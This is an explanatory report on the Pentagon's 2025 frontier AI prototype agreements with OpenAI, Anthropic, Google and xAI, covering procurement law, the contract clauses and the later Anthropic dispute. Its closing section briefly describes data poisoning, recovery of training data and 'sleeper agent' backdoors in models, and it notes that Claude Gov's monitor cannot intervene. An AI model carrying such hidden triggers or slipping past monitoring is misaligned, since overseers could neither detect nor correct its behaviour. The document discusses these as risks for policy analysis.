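# The 2025 Pentagon frontier AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

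## What were the awards, and who were the parties?

In June and July 2025, the United States Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made agreements with four AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each agreement let the department spend up to $200 million on prototype AI tools for military operations and office work. At about the same time, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, arranged for civilian agencies to get the same companies' products for a dollar or less.

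The four companies build frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to extend the agreements to classified networks on terms that Anthropic refused. The resulting dispute over whether the developer or the government may limit a model's military use reached two federal courts.

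### The announcements of June and July 2025

OpenAI received the first award, which the Pentagon announced on 16 June 2025 in its daily list of new contracts, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). (The Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and its older notices are now on a website with that name.) According to the notice, OpenAI would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means the running of the organisation, such as its purchasing and records.

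OpenAI's own account emphasized administrative work. In the post that launched OpenAI for Government, a new umbrella for its public-sector work, OpenAI (2025) wrote of transforming the department's "administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchasing, and cyber defense. The post does not mention warfighting, and it gives a narrower picture of the award than the official notice does.

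Four weeks later, on 14 July, CDAO announced the other three awards in a press release that named all four companies. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) contains almost identically worded notices for Anthropic, Google's public-sector subsidiary and a firm called AIQ Phase LLC. The name xAI does not appear in them. AIQ Phase must be the entity through which xAI signed, since the other companies in the press release all have notices under their own names.

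Anthropic, Google and xAI each published an announcement the same day or soon after. Anthropic described a two-year agreement (the Pentagon's notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026) under which it would build prototypes adapted to defense data, help officials anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange technical findings with the department. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) mostly lists what the department "may deploy", including Google's specialised AI chips, its Agentspace software for building AI agents, and its American data centers. xAI (2025) launched a line of government products and promised custom models for national security customers.

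Accounts differ on when OpenAI's agreement began. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain, says all four agreements were signed in July 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* dates OpenAI's award to 17 June. The Pentagon's notice is dated 16 June, and the procurement-record site HigherGov lists the agreement's original end date as 15 June 2026, which fits a one-year term starting in mid-June. The July date probably comes from the joint press release.

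### What CDAO said the awards were for

CDAO (2025) gave the purpose of the awards as developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". A generative AI model produces text, images or other content when a user asks for it. An AI agent also acts on what it has produced, by operating other software. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* illustrates the difference with a holiday. A generative model can draw up an itinerary and suggest hotels, while an agent can also book the rooms with the traveller's credit card. In an agentic workflow, software carries out some or all of the steps in a job that a person would otherwise do. A military staff might, for instance, have an agent collect the day's readiness reports, reconcile the figures, draft a summary and send it up the chain of command.

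Breaking Defense pointed out at the time that the "variety of mission areas" was vague. In the press release, Doug Matty, then head of CDAO, mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business systems, which excludes very little. Breaking Defense added that the military had already tried AI agents for staff work, and that it severely restricted but did not prohibit projects to let software use lethal force without human authorization.

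Another reason CDAO gave for the awards was that the department would gain experience with frontier models and the companies would better understand national security needs. The 2025 agreements paid for the companies' help in building new tools, which was separate from ordinary access to chatbots. According to the same press release, military commands and headquarters staff could already use commercial models through an Army service, and other models ran inside existing Pentagon data platforms, including the Maven Smart System.

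### The government offices

CDAO's stated mission is to speed up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. It also sets AI standards for the department, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. CDAO made the awards under its own purchasing authority and promoted this as proof that the Pentagon could move quickly.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices and terms that other agencies can use, partly through a catalogue called the GSA schedule. It did not make the Pentagon awards, but xAI announced its listing on the schedule the same day as its Pentagon award, so press coverage often conflated the two. The near-free offers to civilian agencies came through OneGov, a programme GSA was also pursuing in 2025 to negotiate a single price and set of terms for the whole federal government.

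### The four companies and their earlier defense work

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit. The Intercept reports that until 2024 its terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses. By the time of the award, it already worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory and with civilian agencies such as NASA and the Treasury, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). It had also deployed its models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the national laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons research.

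Anthropic, also of San Francisco, makes the Claude models. R&D World reports that in November 2024 it joined the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to bring Claude into secure government systems. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By July, Claude was running inside military workflows on classified networks through Palantir, which put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in this area.

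Google had the longest record with the Pentagon of the four, though an awkward one. In 2018, after employee protests, it said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to apply AI to military work. It still won a place on the department's main cloud-computing contract, and Kelly's announcement cites work for the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Some of Google's cloud systems were also authorized to handle secret and top-secret data. In 2025 it dropped a pledge, described by The Intercept, not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies mainly meant to injure people. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal AI portal for unclassified work, and Google Cloud supplied its first model, Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join until 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok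 and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

xAI was the newcomer. Elon Musk owned it, and its main product was the chatbot Grok. Its July 2025 announcement names no earlier defense customer and says that models would "soon" be available in classified environments. Musk had recently led the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency and then fallen out with the president, which DefenseScoop noted in its report of the award. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in 2026. That is why SpaceX, and not xAI, appears as a party to the Pentagon's classified-network agreements of May 2026.

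### The contract terms

Each of the four awards, including OpenAI's of June 2025, is an **other transaction agreement**, a legally binding agreement that federal agencies often use for research and prototypes. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes such agreements as flexible and free of some of the regulations that govern traditional contracts. Google's earlier cloud award was a conventional contract. News reports and the companies themselves usually call the four newer awards "contracts" too.

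A **ceiling** is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it may spend far less. An **obligation** is money the government has legally committed to pay. The award notice for Google's cloud contract, AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*, lists a ceiling of $9 billion and no money obligated on the day of the award. The government was to obligate money later, through individual orders. In the 2025 agreements, the Pentagon initially obligated just under $2 million to each company, against the $200 million ceiling reported in headlines.

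### Safety frameworks and usage policies

Developers publish two kinds of document about their models' risks, and readers can easily mistake a promise about one for a promise about the other.

A **safety framework** names dangerous capabilities a model could have, sets a threshold for each, and specifies the safeguards the developer must have in place once a model reaches that threshold. For example, if tests show that a new model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, a framework with a threshold for that capability would require the developer to add protection, perhaps stronger security against theft of the model and filters on dangerous requests. The test result triggers this requirement, even if no customer has ever asked the model about biology.

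A **usage policy** covers what a customer does with a model. Anthropic's terms for national security customers, for example, barred them from using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", a phrase from the 2026 appeals court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A customer could break the surveillance rule with a model far below every threshold in a safety framework, because sorting through millions of messages takes no unusual ability. And a customer might use a model that has crossed a threshold for biological weapons only to summarise travel claims, which would fully comply with the usage policy.

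In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that all the Pentagon's uses "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". This commitment covered how the Pentagon would use the models. The statement did not specify whether OpenAI would test the models it built for the Pentagon against the thresholds in its safety framework, or what it would do if a model crossed one.

Developers also limit their models by training them to decline certain requests. Each such case is called a **refusal**. For example, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help rank targets for drone strikes. A developer can loosen this training for one customer without changing the wording of its usage policy.

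### Chronology

- 16 June 2025: The Pentagon announces OpenAI's agreement.
- 14 July 2025: CDAO announces the agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- 21 August 2025: GSA (2025) announces a OneGov agreement with Google for "Gemini for Government".
- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.
- 26 February 2026: Anthropic rejects the Pentagon's demand that it accept such a term.
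- 27 February 2026: OpenAI signs an amended agreement that covers classified networks.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with several companies, SpaceX among them; DW reports that Anthropic is not.
- 27 August 2026: A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic and blocks the designation, but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, reports.
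- 8 September 2026: The Intercept reports on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.
- 25 September 2026: In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington rules 2–1 for the Pentagon, the outcome reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear that case; the request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it.

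## How were the companies chosen, and how much money was committed?

The Pentagon's first commitment to each company was 1% of the $200 million ceiling. By March 2026, the date of the latest public record for any of the agreements, OpenAI's total had grown by one dollar. It is less clear how CDAO chose the four companies. Procurement records list every award as "competed" but don't identify a solicitation or give the number of bidders. A former Pentagon contracting official said xAI's award "came out of nowhere".

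### How a prototype agreement works

The Pentagon made all four awards under section 4022 of title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces. As amended in December 2024, the section, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, lets designated defense officials pay for prototypes that would make the department's personnel more effective or improve its equipment. Its definition of a prototype includes business processes and any "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a project to adapt ChatGPT or Claude to military records would qualify even though the underlying model is already on sale.

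Before signing, the official has to establish that the project meets one of four conditions:

- At least one nonprofit research institution or "nontraditional defense contractor" takes a significant part in it.
- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

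The four companies qualified as nontraditional contractors. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial site's copy of the procurement record for OpenAI's agreement, has the entry "Non-Traditional Significant Participation" and reports no outside funding. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* for Google, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase have the same entries. Legally, a firm is nontraditional if it has not, in the past year, done defense work under the government's full cost accounting standards, which dictate how large contractors calculate what they charge. Companies that sell commercial products at commercial prices are mostly exempt from those standards, so even a large firm like Google, which already had a place on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, can qualify.

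Large agreements need higher approval. If the department expects a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, including all options, the head of the contracting activity (the official in charge of an office's purchasing) must approve the agreement and cannot delegate the decision. That official must determine in writing that the project meets one of the four conditions and that this kind of agreement is essential to its success. Above $500 million, the agency's senior procurement executive decides instead and must find that the agreement is essential to critical national security objectives. Congress must also receive 30 days' notice.

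At $200 million each, the 2025 agreements fall in the middle band. A single agreement for $800 million would have needed the higher approval and the advance notice to Congress. But the four companies are rivals, which gave CDAO an ordinary reason to sign separate agreements.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, other transactions are exempt from standard contracting regulations, the Competition in Contracting Act and the Contract Disputes Act. The first act requires agencies to open most contracts to all bidders, and the second sets out how companies and the government settle claims against each other. The parties can even negotiate who owns data and intellectual property.

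Officials must still follow federal procurement ethics rules and use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable", a standard that leaves them far more room than the Competition in Contracting Act does. An agreement with payments of more than $5 million must also normally let the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, examine the company's records. The contracting office can waive this audit requirement after explaining its reasons to Congress. The requirement also does not cover a company that has made no other agreement containing a government audit clause in the previous year, which might have exempted a newcomer such as xAI.

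For a company, the most valuable feature comes at the end. A firm with a working prototype has often had to wait for a production contract, and could run out of money in the meantime. The defense industry calls this gap the Valley of Death. Under a change Congress made in 2015, the department can go straight from a prototype to production with the same company and no new competition. Two conditions apply:

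1. The department used competitive procedures to choose the participants in the first place.
2. The participants completed the prototype successfully. The department itself decides whether they did.

The original solicitation need not have mentioned production. If the follow-on award will cost more than $100 million, a senior acquisition official must also find it essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress.

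Procurement records list the 2025 selection as "competed". This matters because the department could buy a successful prototype for wider use without seeking competing offers only if the original selection counted as competitive. For example, if OpenAI built an agent that reconciles supply records and the department judged the trial a success, the department could then buy the agent for the whole military without asking Google, Anthropic or any other company for an offer.

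Defense technology companies have lobbied for wider use of these agreements, and in 2025 Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts about 1,700 awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Obama, encouraged their use in some cases, but told the magazine that they carry a "risk of corruption" and that a poorly written one makes it very hard to hold the company to account for its work. It is unclear how far a rejected company can challenge such an award in court.

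### The four awards

The Pentagon's notices describe each award as a "fixed amount" agreement, which means the parties set the price in advance instead of the company billing for its costs. OpenAI's agreement is numbered HQ0883-25-9-0012, and the Department of War's list for 14 July 2025 gives the next three numbers to Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase. Each of the four notices lists a value of $200,000,000, an immediate obligation of $1,999,998 from the 2025 research and development budget, and an estimated completion date of July 2026.

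The remaining details, from HigherGov's copies of the procurement records, are as follows.

| Company | Agreement number | Start | End | Total obligated | Record last modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June 2025 | 15 June 2027 (originally 15 June 2026) | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 |
| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
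| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| AIQ Phase (xAI) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |

The first obligations total $7,999,992, against combined ceilings of $800 million. The obligations average about $2 million per company, enough to pay a handful of engineers for a year. The government could spend the remaining $792 million, but it did not commit to any of it. The word "value" in the notices is therefore misleading. Google Cloud and Anthropic were more exact in their announcements, where both called the $200 million a ceiling.

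The identical sums suggest that CDAO set the amount itself and offered it to all four companies. Negotiating with each company over a particular piece of work would more likely have produced different prices.

Evidence beyond the process of elimination also suggests that AIQ Phase LLC is xAI's contracting entity. Axios reported that on 14 July, the date of AIQ Phase's notice, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Ithildin's *xAI*, an unsigned web dossier, reports that the federal register of contractors lists AIQ Phase at an xAI office address in Palo Alto.

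The dossier would be a poor source on its own. For instance, it places a registration step from November 2025 two weeks before an award made in July 2025. But its two registration codes for AIQ Phase match those in the procurement record, so it at least describes the right firm. OpenAI and Google also signed through separate entities, OpenAI Public Sector LLC and Google Public Sector LLC, whose names are easier to recognise.

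### Why the notices say 2026 and the records say 2027

Anthropic announced a two-year agreement on the same day that the Pentagon's notice estimated completion in one year. Procurement records support Anthropic's figure. The records for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase date from August 2025 and list end dates in July 2027, so these agreements probably included the second year from the start. OpenAI's agreement, by contrast, originally ran for one year, and an amendment later added a second.

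None of the announcements explains the discrepancy. July 2026 is a month after the original end date of OpenAI's agreement and a year before those of the other three. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* gave the same date for OpenAI in June 2025, so CDAO had already settled on that month before it made the last three awards.

The best guess is that CDAO expected the first round of prototypes, which the initial $2 million paid for, to be finished by July 2026, and that the agreements ran longer to leave room for more. Someone may also have made a clerical error in the first notice and copied it into the others.

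### Money added since the first obligation

OpenAI's record shows a total of $1,999,999 at the end of March 2026. HigherGov does not explain the extra dollar, which may be a nominal sum attached to an amendment that changed other terms.

Other terms had changed by then. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and the government agreed on amendment P00003 on 6 February 2026, and three weeks later OpenAI signed the version that covers classified networks. The Intercept also found that newer versions of the companies' contracts listed additional deliverables, though the government redacted the descriptions. OpenAI's procurement record from a month later shows only the new end date and the dollar. Either the Pentagon had not yet put more money into the agreement, or it was paying for the additional work in a way not recorded under this number.

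The latest public records for the other three companies, Google, Anthropic and xAI, are from August 2025, a month after the awards. They show only the first obligation, as one would expect that early, and give no evidence about what the companies received in 2026.

Public databases are a poor guide to other transactions in general. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that these agreements do not appear on USAspending, the usual site for looking up federal contracts, and that the Pentagon sends Congress an unpublished yearly list. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had, what they were worth or which had moved from prototype to production. Congress's audit office found in September 2025 that the data were still unreliable.

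That same month, DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reported that no public contracting records for the four agreements had appeared online. The records now on HigherGov are dated August, so they probably existed by then but were not yet public. The Pentagon normally holds back its procurement data for 90 days.

HigherGov's records of the agreements need careful reading. They list a "potential award" of about $2 million for each agreement, and the $200 million ceiling appears only in the text of the Pentagon notice copied below that figure. The four potential awards add up to about $8 million, or 1% of the combined $800 million ceiling. The site lists Las Vegas as the location of OpenAI's work, while the notice places most of it in the Washington area. Anthropic's page still lists Dianne Feinstein, who died in 2023, as a senator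 for California.

Even a complete record of these four agreements would not show everything the Pentagon pays the companies. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, for example, so any payment for that use would probably fall under one of Palantir's contracts. The statute on which section 4022 builds, published on GovInfo, also exempts certain information that companies submit from mandatory release under the Freedom of Information Act for five years.

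### How CDAO chose the four

CDAO was preparing to test frontier AI before the Trump administration took office. In December 2024 it set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which was to run four "Frontier AI pilots" with the Defense Innovation Unit, according to Clark's *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*. Two pilots were for warfighting and two for enterprise management. They came from a list of 15 possible uses for generative AI, including command and control, software development and cyber security. The list drew on the findings of a task force that had studied the technology since August 2023.

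CDAO planned to try the tools with military commands in small experiments and to build closed test environments on government networks. On the same day, it promised $40 million in research funding for small and nontraditional businesses working on generative AI. That is five times what it first obligated to the four large developers in 2025.

The 2025 awards probably grew out of the pilots, although Clark does not name any companies that would supply the pilots. The awards came from the same office, used the same term, "frontier AI", and had the same division into warfighting and enterprise work.

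The procurement records list all four awards as "Competed" and the method as "Program Solicitation". In a program solicitation, an agency describes what it needs and invites companies to propose solutions, without following the prescribed steps of an ordinary request for bids. The Defense Innovation Unit has used a similar method, the commercial solutions opening, since the 2010s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares it to the television show *Shark Tank*. Companies pitch with short papers, slides and video demonstrations, and the agency can pick several winners. The Pentagon treats commercial solutions openings as competitive, so a company that wins a prototype agreement through one can later receive a production award without bidding again.

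"Competed" therefore means only that the department reported using a competitive process, not that many companies took part or that CDAO ranked their proposals against one another. All four records list the number of bidders as "Not Applicable" and the related solicitation as "None". HigherGov's summaries call the awards "full & open", a phrase from ordinary procurement law that the site may well generate automatically. Without the solicitation, an outsider cannot tell who else applied, what the criteria were or whether all four winners faced the same deadline.

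A former contracting official said xAI's award "came out of nowhere," according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's “Grok”* (2025), which also includes the claim that the other companies had been under consideration for months. The office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* cites reports that xAI was a "late-in-the-game addition" that nobody had considered for such work until March 2025. Ithildin traces both claims to NBC News, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

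If the reports are right, xAI went from no contact to an award in about four months, after Musk had joined the administration as an adviser. The timing raises the question of how xAI was chosen, but it does not show that Musk intervened. It could also have an innocent explanation, because Grok 3, the first xAI model to compete with the best from the other three companies, came out only in February 2025. An office that wanted all the leading American developers would have had little reason to include xAI much earlier. If the solicitation was still open in the spring, xAI could have competed on the same terms as the rest. If the Pentagon instead added xAI after the competition had closed, the "competed" entry in its record and any production award that relied on it would be hard to defend.

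The Pentagon has not publicly said which of these happened. When DefenseScoop asked about Warren's concerns in September 2025, a spokesperson said only that the department answers congressional correspondence directly. xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions.

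## What work did the agreements call for?

The 2025 agreements called for the four companies to build prototypes, adapt their models to military problems, exchange information with the Pentagon and help it anticipate the risks of future models. Most of the public wording comes from about a dozen passages that The Intercept quoted from contract papers it obtained through a lawsuit. The government heavily redacted many of the papers, so the agreements may include terms that are missing from the quoted passages.

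The outlet attributes some terms to all the companies and others only to Google:

| Term | Companies |
|---|---|
| Prototypes to improve military advantage or decision-making | All four |
| Refinement of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems | All four |
| Two-way information sharing | All four |
| Tabletop exercises | All four |
| Risk forecasting and "threat ideation" exercises | "The AI companies", apparently all four |
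| Briefings on adversaries' use of AI | Google |
| Seminars on "responsible AI" | Google |

Google may not be the only company with the last two duties. The Intercept mentions Google's seminars as an example, and the redacted parts of the other companies' papers could contain similar terms.

### The purpose and the prototypes

The agreements called for prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. That description would fit almost anything a military buys. The wording probably serves a legal function, because it echoes the test that section 4022 sets for prototypes.

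The Intercept gives the intended applications as warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. It does not quote a list of specific tools, and there may not have been one at the start. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the pilot would "scope" possible uses and that the applications were "yet to be determined", though they could draw on all the company's services. Anthropic similarly said it would first work with defense staff to find out where AI could help most, then develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data".

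According to DefenseScoop, CDAO's 2024 list of candidate warfighting uses included operational planning, logistics, weapons development and testing, uncrewed and autonomous systems, intelligence, and cyber operations. Its list of enterprise uses included human resources, health records, legal analysis, and purchasing. A company could have started with an agent that checks purchase orders against a budget or with one that drafts options for a commander.

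An anonymous CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the department wanted the companies' staff to help build agents that would "increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". OpenAI's launch post focused on administrative work and cyber defense, but its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the contract would also explore how its tools could "improve military operations", and that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Under that policy, OpenAI could presumably build a planning tool for a combat unit but not software that aims the unit's guns.

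The first payments, just under $2 million per company, also suggest that the early work was modest. That sum would cover a few trial tools and the briefings and workshops that take up much of the quoted text.

### Refining the models

All four agreements provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models to address real-world challenges". The examples are intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

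Iterative refinement means repeated rounds of trial and correction. Suppose a company builds an agent that sorts a drone unit's reports by urgency. Analysts run it on old reports and tell the engineers which urgent ones it missed. The engineers then change the agent's instructions, connect it to better data or fine-tune the underlying model (train it further on a smaller set of examples from that task). Then the analysts test it again.

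Fine-tuning changes the model, so it matters whether a company keeps the military version separate from the models it sells to everyone else, but the quoted passages don't specify this. They also don't define "autonomous systems", which could include an armed drone, an unarmed supply vehicle or software that acts on its own. CDAO's 2024 list paired "autonomous" with "uncrewed", so the office probably meant vehicles, armed or unarmed.

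Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that under these terms engineers were helping the department build "AI systems for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The quoted contract text does not use those words, but they are a reasonable guess about where intelligence analysis can lead. According to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. The military later used the resulting technology to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. However, the quoted contract text does not show that any company built a targeting tool under the 2025 agreements.

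Goodfriend also argued that the clause casts doubt on the "firm red lines" Anthropic and OpenAI later drew around autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, since both companies had already agreed to work on autonomous systems. This inference is weaker, because a company could help an uncrewed cargo boat navigate and still refuse to let its model select people to attack. Anthropic's restriction covered lethal autonomous warfare, not autonomy in general, and it applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude at all times, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

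### The security level

None of the quoted passages sets a security level for the prototypes. The surrounding evidence points to networks for sensitive but unclassified information.

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 are the highest for unclassified material. They cover controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files and some technical drawings, which officials must protect even though it is not secret. Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks, and the War Department listed those two levels in its 2026 announcement of the classified-network agreements.

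According to the California court, the Pentagon and GSA authorized Claude for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, a month before Anthropic's award. The original agreements probably didn't cover classified networks, since the Pentagon needed new terms for them in 2026.

The prototypes did not have access to secrets, but the people working on them may have had it. The Intercept reports that Google would give its briefings on adversaries in both classified and unclassified settings. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted after 18 months of vetting, and xAI advertised engineers with government clearances. An engineer might therefore know classified details of a mission while working on an unclassified prototype meant to support it.

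### What each side tells the other

The "information sharing" provision, which The Intercept found in all four agreements, covers information going in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies:

- "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", meaning sets of military tasks with known answers, on which a company can score its model;
- briefings on military missions and threats;
- the department's plans and strategies for adopting AI.

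In return, the companies provide access to their best language models and "feedback on DoD strategies for frontier AI adoption". They also brief the department on how their models perform, how customers use or may soon use them, and where the technology is heading. OpenAI made a similar offer to government customers in general, promising them "insight into what's coming next".

Sharing benchmark data is useful to both sides, but it can make test scores less reliable. An intelligence officer can learn little from a general reasoning test about whether a model can spot a false report, and a company can't easily build a realistic test without military examples. Once it has those examples, however, the company may train on them, deliberately or not, and the model's score then rises even if its ability on fresh cases doesn't. An office that shares such data would need to keep a second set of tasks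 that no supplier has seen. Whether CDAO did so is not public.

According to the provision, the briefings on missions and threats are meant to "inform development / release of technologies". For example, a company might learn that a hostile intelligence service is looking for flaws in a certain kind of network, and then hold back a feature that would help find them. Under this wording, the Pentagon could influence such a decision but not make it.

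Both lists are loosely worded. The Intercept says the companies "were approved to receive" information that "could include" the listed items, so a company probably had no right to demand a threat briefing. The topics on the companies' list for briefings are joined by "or", so a firm could talk about case studies and future trends and leave out its model's failures.

Google agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI", and all four companies were to comment on how the Pentagon should adopt the technology they sell. Toh and Ayoub warn that industry leaders are gaining influence over the purchasing, testing and oversight of products in which they have a financial stake. A department new to a technology needs to hear from the people who make it, and CDAO could check each company's claims against those of its three rivals. But this would do little to correct a shared bias towards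 buying more AI, because all four companies gain if the Pentagon spends more on it.

### Exercises and training

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to take part in "tabletop exercises" with the Pentagon, in which people talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do at each stage, without moving troops or equipment. One might begin with an AI agent that orders spare parts during a conflict in the Pacific. The organisers announce that someone has fed it false stock figures, and the players have to work out who would notice, who has the authority to switch the agent off and how the unit would get its parts in the meantime. Such an exercise can expose a gap in the chain of command before anyone has built the agent, but it can't measure how often a real agent would act on false figures.

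The agreements also provided for presentations at technical meetings, on subjects such as model performance and examples of use. Google's documents add several seminars on "responsible AI", a broad term for making AI systems reliable, lawful and accountable, but The Intercept does not say what they would cover. The Pentagon's view of responsible AI changed soon afterwards. In a heading of his January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by the California court, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" about it with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

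### The risk-forecasting clause

Under one clause, the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which is the closest the quoted text comes to safety reporting. Risk forecasting means predicting what could go wrong with a technology, and threat ideation means brainstorming how someone might use it to do harm. In an exercise, a company's specialists might tell officers that next year's model will probably find software flaws without human help. The group would then work out how an adversary could exploit that ability and which systems to protect first.

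According to the agreements, the companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and know what is coming next in their field, so they could use the exercises to help the department understand the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features". The stated aim is "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks".

"Strategic surprise" is a military term for a development, usually an opponent's, that catches a country unprepared. The phrase suggests that the Pentagon was at least as interested in what adversaries might do with AI as in defects in the companies' products. The Intercept describes the exercises as predictions about the companies' own products, but the quoted words cover frontier models in general, which could include a Chinese model. Anthropic's announcement is closer to the broader reading, since the company offered its "advanced risk forecasting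 capabilities" as a way to anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

On either reading, the clause concerns future models. It does not cover the prototype that an analyst is already trying out.

As quoted, the clause requires only the exercises. It sets no level of capability at which anyone must act. It does not require a company to hand over its safety test results, report an accident or delay a release, and it gives neither side a right to stop using a model. Suppose a company warns the Pentagon during a March exercise that its next model may be able to break into computer networks, and its own tests in May confirm this. The March exercise already meets the company's duty under the clause. A safety framework with a threshold for hacking would require new safeguards after the May result.

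The information-sharing provision might fill part of this gap, since a briefing on model performance could include safety tests, but a company could choose to discuss something else.

Good forecasts also depend on knowing how people use a model, and Anthropic, at least, cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, according to the California court. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Unless the Pentagon described its experience, the company would have had to predict military risks largely from civilian use. Anthropic's announcement did mention an exchange of "operational feedback", so the Pentagon may have shared some of that experience.

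### Did the awards come before proper testing?

In July 2025 DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards. Its article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* includes CDAO's reply and criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy.

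Khlaaf objected that military testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than CDAO had spent on the awards. She pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office, which oversees tests of whether equipment works in realistic conditions. She thought, based on published evaluations, that the four companies' models would probably not meet the standard for critical military systems.

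She accepted that some experimental projects can do without such tests, but she thought this one needed them because CDAO had said the work would address critical national security challenges and because an experiment can itself do harm. If engineers fine-tune a model on military data, an outsider who can question the model may be able to recover some of that data from its answers. An adversary may have planted false material in the web pages a company used to train its model. A model may also contain a "sleeper agent", a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Office work carries risks too, because small errors in routine documents can end up affecting intelligence and command decisions.

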